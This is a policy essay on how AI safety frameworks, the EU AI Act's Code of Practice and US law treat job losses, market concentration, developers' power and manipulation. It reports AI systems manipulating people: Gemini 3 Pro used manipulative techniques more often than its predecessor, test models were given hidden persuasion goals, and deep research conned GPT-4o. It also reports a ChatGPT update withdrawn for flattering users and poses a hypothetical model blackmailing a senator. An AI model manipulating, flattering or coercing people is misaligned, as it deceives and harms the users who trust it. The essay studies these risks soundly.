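The European Union started with a much broader law. Its AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Mass unemployment could plausibly count as harm to society as a whole.

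The act leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to draft it, and nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society took part. The experts received 354 responses to their first draft and 336 to their second, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

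The first draft, from November 2024, listed six risks: cyberattack, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a response from a company that hosts openly available models, objected that the list largely followed the frameworks of a few large developers. Hugging Face thought this was because the drafters needed measures that developers might accept, and the largest ones had already shown they were willing to work on these topics. It wanted more attention to accidents from hasty commercial use, such as errors by AI systems that decide who gets unemployment benefits. Its account of the drafters' incentives is plausible, though it has its own interest, since it argued that the chosen risks were unusually expensive for small and open developers to assess.

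The European Commission's second draft, published that December, set out how the experts had chosen risks. They considered whether major international guidance recognised a risk, whether a developer could assess it, and whether existing work had shown that somebody could assess at least part of it. The last consideration favours risks that companies already test for. A risk that every developer had ignored would have trouble qualifying, however serious it was. The same draft acknowledged that a developer might sometimes be able to assess a risk without being able to reduce it. Job losses fit that description fairly well, and the same reasoning would have justified requiring developers to report on a model's office skills without requiring them to prevent layoffs.

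The table follows the list from the second draft to the final text.

| Version | Risks that signatories must always assess | Closest that the wider list comes to jobs, markets or power | Status of the wider list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of human oversight, manipulation, illegal discrimination | Economic stability, human agency, system-wide reliance on a few models | Signatories must consider it |
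| Third draft, March 2025 | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation | Stability of the financial system, democratic processes | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation | Economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power | Signatories must draw on it |

The third draft caused the biggest dispute, because it dropped discrimination from the compulsory list and made the rest of the wider list optional. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, called the range of optional risks "shockingly broad". Caroli had helped to write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer, and the other two were taking part in the drafting. All three suspected corporate pressure, and they reported that someone at a workshop had defended lighter requirements as a way to keep Europe from missing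 out on AI innovation. This one anonymous remark suggests that the drafters were considering more than the wording of the act, but it doesn't prove that companies dictated the change.

The legal argument was about what makes a risk systemic. The drafters focused on dangers that arise from the exceptional abilities of the newest models. The act's lead negotiators disagreed in a public letter to the Commission, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues agreed with them that a risk can also be systemic because so many people use a model. The act's phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" supports the drafters' view, while "due to their reach" supports the negotiators'. The dispute matters for employment because a model can displace many workers by being cheap and widely used, even if it is no more capable than last year's best.

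Civil society groups added practical objections. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT)'s *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the act's own definition includes fundamental rights. A joint letter published by CDT (2025) warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had chosen for itself, and that the company could refuse to tell its business customers about the others. In April, 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) argued that developers affect people's rights through how they train and adjust a model, so they can't leave these harms for others to address. These objections centred on discrimination, privacy and democracy. The same argument would have been harder to make about employment, because a developer can retrain a model that discriminates but can't prevent job losses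 that way without making the model less useful.

### What the final European text requires

The critics got part of what they wanted. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the final Code that covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to always assess the same four risks. It also requires them to list other risks that might be systemic, drawing on examples that include "economic security" and "risks from concentration of power".

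The examples don't include jobs or unemployment. In Brussels, "economic security" usually refers to supply chains, critical technology and dependence on foreign powers, so a company could reasonably read it without considering job losses. Concentration of power is a more significant addition. The Code doesn't define the term or limit it to governments, so a developer that follows the instruction sincerely should consider its own power.

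A company that decides such a risk is systemic has to follow a demanding procedure. It has to write scenarios, gather evidence, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It must then set criteria for acceptable risk, and it can't release the model unless the risk meets them. The criteria must include measurable levels of capability for the four compulsory risks, but the company can use different criteria for any other risk that capability levels don't suit.

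This flexibility partly answers the defenders' argument that no test of a model can predict what employers or governments will do with it. The European Commission expects companies to look beyond model tests, and suggests market analyses, forecasts, interviews with experts and surveys of the people affected. A developer could use all of these to study its effect on claims processors or its own influence over a ministry.

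But a company could also put concentration of power on its list, conclude that the risk isn't systemic, and do nothing further. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely. The company should also consider how fast the harm would arrive and how hard it would be to reverse, criteria close to the tests Meta and OpenAI already use.

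ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that campaigns for responsible AI, objects in its assessment *GPAI Code of Practice* to leaving such judgements to "commercial actors". It nevertheless welcomes the code's final text for ending the distinction between selected risks and other risks. That seems too generous, since four risks are still included automatically while every other risk must first qualify.

So far the wider list has had no visible effect on the companies' frameworks, including the one OpenAI wrote partly to meet its European duties. Companies may have considered economic security and concentrated power in their confidential reports to the Commission's AI Office, but the public would see a summary at most. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 and could ask each signatory what it concluded about concentration of power and why. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it would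 have to show by other means that it complies with the act.

A model that never goes on sale is harder to regulate. Signatories to the Code must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market. The Code also covers a developer's own use of such models, but how it applies is much less clear if the developer never intends to sell the model. ALLAI warns about these internal models and mentions misuse by insiders. California's quarterly summaries cover internal use, but only for a short list of harms that leaves out most seizures of power. A law that combined Europe's list with California's reporting would deal with the executive's plot much better than either does now.

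China's government comes closest to covering employment. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists the effect on jobs among the social risks of applying AI. But the document is guidance, and it contains no instruction for developers to hold back a model that threatens jobs.

### Notice and support for workers

Labour law can protect people from the effects of an AI model without mentioning the model. In the United States, the federal WARN Act of 1988 requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. In the European Union, employers must consult workers' representatives and notify a public authority before they make collective redundancies. A government therefore often learns about large job cuts before they happen, whether the cause is AI, a recession or poor management.

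These laws can miss the kind of job loss that AI seems most likely to cause. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims processors in one building and uses AI to cut 200 of them. The federal rule for mass layoffs generally applies only if the employer dismisses at least 500 people at a site, or at least 50 if they make up a third or more of the staff there. The cut meets neither condition, so the insurer need not warn anyone unless it closes a whole unit. California's stricter rule would normally require notice if the insurer made all the cuts within a month.

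The insurer could also shrink without dismissing anyone. If 15% of its processors leave each year and it doesn't replace them, about 720 of the 1,000 remain after two years (1,000 × 0.85²). No state would receive a notice, and few of those who left would claim unemployment benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in US payroll records, where employers reduced hiring of young people in exposed occupations more than they dismissed them.

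Some officials have tried to record AI's role in job losses. Since 2025 New York has asked employers who file layoff notices whether automation contributed. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies report to the US Department of Labor every quarter how many workers they had laid off, and how many positions they had left unfilled, because of AI. The count of unfilled positions would be more valuable, given the payroll evidence. But employers would have to decide for themselves what AI had caused, and their answers could depend on whether they wanted to impress investors or avoid bad headlines.

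Financial support has similar gaps. US unemployment insurance pays people who lose a job regardless of the cause, which is an advantage over any fund that requires proof of AI's role, but it usually pays nothing to graduates who never found a first job. Another US programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, paid for retraining and extra income support for people who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. It didn't cover jobs lost to software, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022. The European Union's equivalent fund does cover automation, but generally only after at least 200 redundancies.

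The defenders are therefore right that governments already have institutions for job losses and can use them without a developer's help. Those institutions would probably cope with a moderate rise in layoffs, but they are poorly designed for a fall in hiring. None of the laws described here requires a developer to warn a labour ministry if its next model can do far more office work than the last one.

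### What competition law can and can't do

The law covers market concentration better than the other two omissions, and competition authorities have already looked at AI. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency's staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and skilled workers.

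Courts have acted as well. In August 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 the judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app. A company would be unlikely to impose such a ban on itself through a safety framework.

But the government had brought the case in October 2020, so the remedy took almost five years. In the market for business AI, OpenAI lost nearly half its share in two years. A case on that timetable could easily end after the market had corrected itself, or after the leader had moved too far ahead for any remedy to help. American law also punishes anticompetitive conduct, not size. A developer that got ahead because its models improved themselves, without signing exclusive contracts or buying rivals, could hold a monopoly without breaking the law.

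Competition law can also discourage companies from working together on safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement with one another by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The leaders' statements may not be enough to prove this, since people can share an opinion without making a deal, and US law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a policy. A private agreement to delay products would carry much more legal risk.

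The companies disagree about how much antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety, while Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce then consulted antitrust experts in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

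Guidance seems better than a waiver. The companies that would use a waiver already hold most of the business market, and regular private meetings between their leaders could help them coordinate on prices or on who gets access to new models. Regulators could publish a list of permitted subjects, such as test results, security incidents and limits on insiders, none of which requires an agreement to sell less. A joint decision to hold back models to protect jobs would still be risky, and only legislation could make it clearly lawful.

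### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed none of the main proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members were far from agreement and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

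The proposals have become stronger since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
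| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the measures Hashim and colleagues describe concerns employment or market share. The SAFE AI Act could still affect jobs indirectly. If the regulator limited how quickly models improved, employers would automate more slowly and labour ministries would have longer to prepare. But the regulator would presumably base the limit on the danger of losing control of AI, so the permitted pace might be far too fast for the labour market or slower than necessary.

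The draft would do more about developers' own power, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before they sold them. A chief executive would find it harder to keep an extraordinary capability secret with government staff in the building. The liability rule would do less, because it would hold developers responsible for *unintended* actions that their models take against other people, and a model that blackmailed a senator on the executive's orders would be doing what its developer intended.

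Government evaluators also create a risk, because a president who wanted to misuse AI would have officials inside every leading company and could threaten to block a release unless the company cooperated. The MONITOR Act raises a similar problem, since Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing licensing approach. Independent testers, as in the MONITOR and FRONTIER acts, would make it harder for one person to control both the companies and the people who check them. Perhaps the safest arrangement would use both government and independent evaluators and have them report to Congress.

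Amodei's own proposal in November included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures resemble the SAFE AI Act in several respects, and they too address dangerous models rather than employment. The waiting period could limit a company's lead, but only if outsiders learned about the model during that time.

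The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican supporter, and it has just one. It would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even on an optimistic timetable, with Congress passing the act in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. Developers will probably release several generations of models before then.

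### Lobbying

A company undermines its own argument if it leaves a problem to the government and then lobbies to stop the government from dealing with it. The evidence that AI companies do this is strongest for safety rules, and it varies considerably by company.

ALLAI complains that the last stages of drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included several closed workshops with developers, after only limited open consultation. It says the result "effectively formalise[s]" the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written. Drafters had good reason to consult the companies, which know most about how their models work. The independent experts who led the drafting also planned extra workshops for civil society, according to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). But the final code requires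 developers to assess only manipulation and the risks most of them already covered, and lets them judge how important the other risks are.

In the United States, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic backed the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safety rules. It would therefore be unfair to judge every developer by the political spending of one company or executive.

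Much of the industry has also wanted Congress to override state AI laws. A broad ban on such laws could have removed state rules about AI in hiring and layoffs along with the safety laws, leaving workers less protected in the states most willing to protect them. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a "remarkable shift".

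Defenders of the frameworks have a better case for leaving jobs and market concentration to governments than for leaving developers' own power to them. Unemployment insurance and competition law existed long before the AI companies did, and a developer would have to fight many other interests to weaken them. Waiting for governments to deal with job losses is therefore reasonable, at least while the losses are gradual. It is a poor way to deal with developers' own power, because rules on that barely exist yet. Legislators also consult the companies those rules would restrain about what is technically possible, and governments increasingly want their products.

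Developers could make it a better one by supporting specific limits on themselves. Amodei's call for evaluators inside the companies counts in Anthropic's favour, because his own company would have to admit them. It would count for more if Anthropic also asked to be legally required to tell those evaluators who can use its strongest model without restrictions and who can change that list.

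## What happened when a societal risk was removed and put back

A developer could add job losses or its own power to its framework without waiting for Congress, and still release the same models on the same dates. No developer has done this for either risk, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done something similar with manipulation, which also does much of its harm through society at large. OpenAI tracked manipulation from 2023, removed it in April 2025 and listed it again in May 2026. Google DeepMind added it in September 2025.

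### OpenAI's scale for persuasion

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, weapons and models that act on their own. Its main worry was that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. A polished podcast or a long conversation on a voter's doorstep takes a person skill and time, which limits how much of either there is. OpenAI therefore rated each model by the kind of human persuasion it could match.

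| Level | What the model can do | Could OpenAI release it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Match a low-quality article | Yes |
| Medium | Match a typical opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Yes |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | No, but development could continue |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their own interests | No, and development had to stop |

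The rules applied to a model with its safeguards in place, so a model rated High without them could still go on sale if they lowered its rating to Medium.

By February 2025 OpenAI's models had reached Medium. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, which covers a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, describes three tests. The main one used posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters scored replies from models and from real users on a scale of 1 to 5, and a random model reply beat a random human one 80 to 90% of the time. In the other two tests, the target was another AI model, GPT-4o. Deep research played a con artist and got GPT-4o to pay in 36% of conversations. It also tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word in 24% of games, compared with 62% for the cheaper o3-mini.

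It's hard to see how any of these tests could have identified a High model. The raters judged how persuasive a reply looked, not whether it changed their minds, and a model can be more persuasive than Reddit users without being able to sway a country. OpenAI more or less conceded this when it wrote that real influence operations often depend on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and that it was reconsidering its approach.

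### The reasons for removing it

Two months later OpenAI dropped the persuasion category. In the second version of its framework, it said that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It also said that persuasion did not meet its new inclusion criteria, but not which criterion it failed. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for models, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also pointed to its support for state bills on labelling AI content. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, said in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that the framework is meant to focus on catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

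In practice, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before releasing them. An AI safety researcher from outside the company told them anonymously that this seemed reasonable. He said persuasion is difficult to test in advance and less clearly harmful than a chemical attack. Goldman and Kahn mention, for example, that chatbots have persuaded people to question conspiracy theories.

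OpenAI's point about society is true, but it also applies to the dangers OpenAI kept in its framework. For models at the Critical biological level, OpenAI promises to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and it makes a similar promise about cyberdefence. Vaccines and hospitals are also part of the answer to biological risk, but OpenAI apparently didn't see that as a reason to remove biology from the framework.

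The framework's criteria are a better reason for leaving out persuasion. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found only one criterion that might exclude it, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can remedy later, but objects that people who have been persuaded of something may not want to remedy it. A model that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything could presumably persuade them that it was harmless.

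This argument is weak for a Medium model, since people read opinion pieces every day and change their minds again, but it is strong for a Critical one, and a framework is supposed to prepare for models that don't exist yet. thezvi also complains that OpenAI did not keep persuasion even as a research category. That seems fair, since a research category doesn't have to meet the criteria.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology was more suspicious. She told Goldman and Kahn that it would be a "troubling trend" if companies gave risks less priority just as their models approached them. The removed risk was indeed at Medium, the highest level at which OpenAI could release a model. But OpenAI kept biology, where its models were also at Medium and, according to the deep research card, "on the cusp" of High. So a wish to avoid an awkward threshold probably doesn't explain the removal,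 at least not by itself.

Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, complained instead on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). He was otherwise happy to see the update. His complaint bears on persuasion because the 2023 framework had promised to test versions tailored to each kind of misuse, and a propagandist would want one tailored to persuasion. The following month Adler, writing as sjadler (2025), recalled in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that his team had built tests for whether ChatGPT could persuade people to vote a certain way. He called testing the most important safety process today, since it lets a company catch bad behaviour before anyone uses the model.

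### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind narrowed the risk to a version it could test. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, which would probably cause severe harm. The change has to come from interactions with the model itself, so large numbers of fake news articles would not obviously count, even if a model had written all of them.

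The company applied the threshold to Gemini 3 Pro that November. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people in Britain first scored their opinion on a topic. Then 421 of them talked to a chatbot instructed to win them over and given manipulative techniques it could use, while the other 189 read cards with common arguments. Everyone scored their opinion again, and the researchers asked whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

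The chatbot beat the cards on most measures. But Gemini 3 Pro's results were not significantly different from those of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google DeepMind judged them to be far below its alert threshold and released the model. The text does not give the effect size that would have reached the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the results were. It also reports that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help someone reach a decision.

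A much larger study followed in March 2026. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A third of the participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and orders to use particular manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up. The rest read cards. The researchers also gave people a chance to act on their new opinion at some cost to themselves, for example by giving up part of a $3 bonus to support a campaign group. (The groups, investment funds and supplements in the study were all fictitious, as participants learned at the end.)

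| Subject | Effect on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on actions, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model changed more people's views | More people would sign a petition, with no clear effect on donations |
| Investment | Both versions changed more people's views | More people staked bonus money, with no clear effect on asking for advice |
| Health supplements | Mixed, and the version without manipulative orders was worse than the cards at strengthening views | No clear effect |

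Instructions to manipulate changed what the model wrote far more than they affected its readers. In the public policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique with such instructions and 8.8% without them, yet both versions were about equally effective. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change of mind. So a developer can't judge how many people a model will sway by counting manipulative sentences, although that would be a much cheaper test.

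The results also varied by country, differing significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States. The test of 610 British people therefore seems a rather weak basis for releasing a model worldwide.

Akbulut and colleagues note that their score for changed minds counts honest persuasion as well as manipulation, and that talking to a chatbot may simply engage people more than reading cards. They did not test models as tools for writing propaganda, and they say the study only partly addresses manipulation of groups or whole societies.

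The last gap is large. Suppose a chatbot with a hidden political goal changes the votes of 2% of the people who ask it about an election. If a million people ask, that is 20,000 votes, which could decide a close race. An experiment might estimate the 2%, and the developer could count the million from its own records, but neither would show whether a rival's chatbot was moving votes the other way. Benchmarks of office work have the same problem.

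### Back on OpenAI's list

OpenAI listed the risk again in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Of the laws and codes that the document addresses, only the EU's code of practice requires developers to assess manipulation, so that code is almost certainly why OpenAI added the risk back. OpenAI now describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and interference in elections.

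OpenAI's entry on manipulation contains little detail. For weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, the company sets out three tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It sets no tiers for manipulation, although the code asks for measurable levels of capability there too. OpenAI says it is in the early stages of developing an approach and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The document is a public summary, so the confidential version may include such levels, but judging by the public one, the company's position is roughly the same as it was after it removed the risk.

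There is a decent case for monitoring. Google DeepMind tests how a model affects one person in one conversation, while OpenAI is mainly worried about campaigns that use many accounts and messages over weeks. Investigators can spot patterns across accounts that no experiment before release would show. However, they can detect a campaign only after it has started, and people may already have voted by the time the accounts are closed.

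Google's threshold for manipulation is also tentative, and Google DeepMind (2026) calls it exploratory. But Frontier Risk notes that the company kept manipulation among its misuse risks when it revised the framework in April. Both companies now list the risk, though only Google has published a threshold for it.

### Whether any release changed

There seems to be no public example of either company delaying or blocking a model because of a persuasion or manipulation score. The closest is a statement in the first version of the deep research card, which OpenAI later retracted, that while the company reconsidered persuasion, "we are only deploying this model in ChatGPT, and not the API", according to All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API*. An API lets other companies build a model into their own software, so withholding it would have made automated persuasion campaigns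 harder to run.

OpenAI then said that the wording was a mistake and that the two matters were unrelated, according to an update to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*. Deep research models reached the API later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. It is impossible to tell from the public record whether concern about persuasion delayed part of a release for a while or the original statement was just badly written.

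There is better evidence that the category affected safeguards. In the deep research card, OpenAI says it strengthened its protections partly because the model had scored Medium in all four areas. It had trained its models to refuse some political persuasion tasks, and it added monitoring for influence operations. Yet when OpenAI abolished the Low and Medium levels in April, it said they had not been "operationally involved" in its work under the framework. Both statements could be true if Medium had no formal consequences but still prompted staff to act. In that case, the category did more good than the written rules suggested.

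The clearest reversal of a release happened outside the framework. In late April 2025, about two weeks after dropping persuasion from its framework, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This episode prompted Adler's post. It supports the case for monitoring, since OpenAI reacted quickly once the update was out, but it also shows a limit of monitoring, because millions of people had already used the flattering version. The old persuasion tests might not have caught the problem either, because they measured how well a model argues, not how readily it agrees.

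A manipulation threshold may still be useful. Google DeepMind reported that its model was well below the threshold, and a threshold doesn't restrict a model that hasn't reached it. OpenAI's biological threshold also restricted no models for at least its first year, but the company now applies strict safeguards because of it.

The category has plainly changed what companies measure and publish. Once OpenAI removed persuasion, it stopped rating new models for it. Google DeepMind had studied manipulation before it had a threshold, but the threshold gave the results a regular place in a safety report. Otherwise, the company would have had no particular reason to tell the public that its new model used manipulative techniques more often than the old one.

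### How far the comparison goes

The lesson about publication should also apply to jobs, since even an exploratory category would have drawn attention to the missing GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra.

Most of the rest is harder to transfer, because manipulation happens between a model and a person. Researchers can randomly choose who talks to the model and measure the difference within an hour, but they can't randomly assign a model to half of a country's insurers. A staged release to a few employers would be a small step in that direction, but there is nothing to randomise for market concentration.

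The remedies also differ. A developer can train a model to refuse to manipulate people and still sell one that argues honestly, since most customers don't want manipulation. There is no equivalent safeguard for jobs, because doing paid work is part of what customers buy the model for. Manipulation is therefore easier to address than job losses, and if listing it in a framework has had only modest effects, merely listing job losses would probably have less effect.

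Developers' own power is closer to manipulation. Google DeepMind made a diffuse risk testable by isolating the part that takes place in a conversation, and a company could similarly isolate insider misuse from the larger problem of its own power. The two risks also overlap. In the experiments, the model had a goal that was hidden from participants. The company that runs a chatbot can give it such a goal in conversations with millions of people, which an ordinary user can't do. A manipulation test therefore partly measures what a developer could do to its own customers, even though Google did not write its threshold with itself in mind.

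Google has gone a little further in its thresholds for automated AI research. Google DeepMind lists a "concentration of economic power" among the dangers behind them, which could follow if some developers automate their research much more than others. It says it set the thresholds by judgement because these dangers are too abstract and new to model with numbers. Flynn and colleagues add that at advanced levels the company will review a safety case before large internal deployments as well as public launches. Google could use that review to ask who inside the company would control the model, though nothing published obliges it to. The thresholds are still a useful precedent because they show that a company worried about a social harm it can't measure can set a threshold for something measurable.

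Because of the European code, OpenAI's documents cover manipulation again, but so far the public has seen only a definition and a preference for monitoring. A regulator that added job losses to the compulsory list would probably get a similar paragraph, unless it also specified which results a company must publish and what the company must do when those results get worse.
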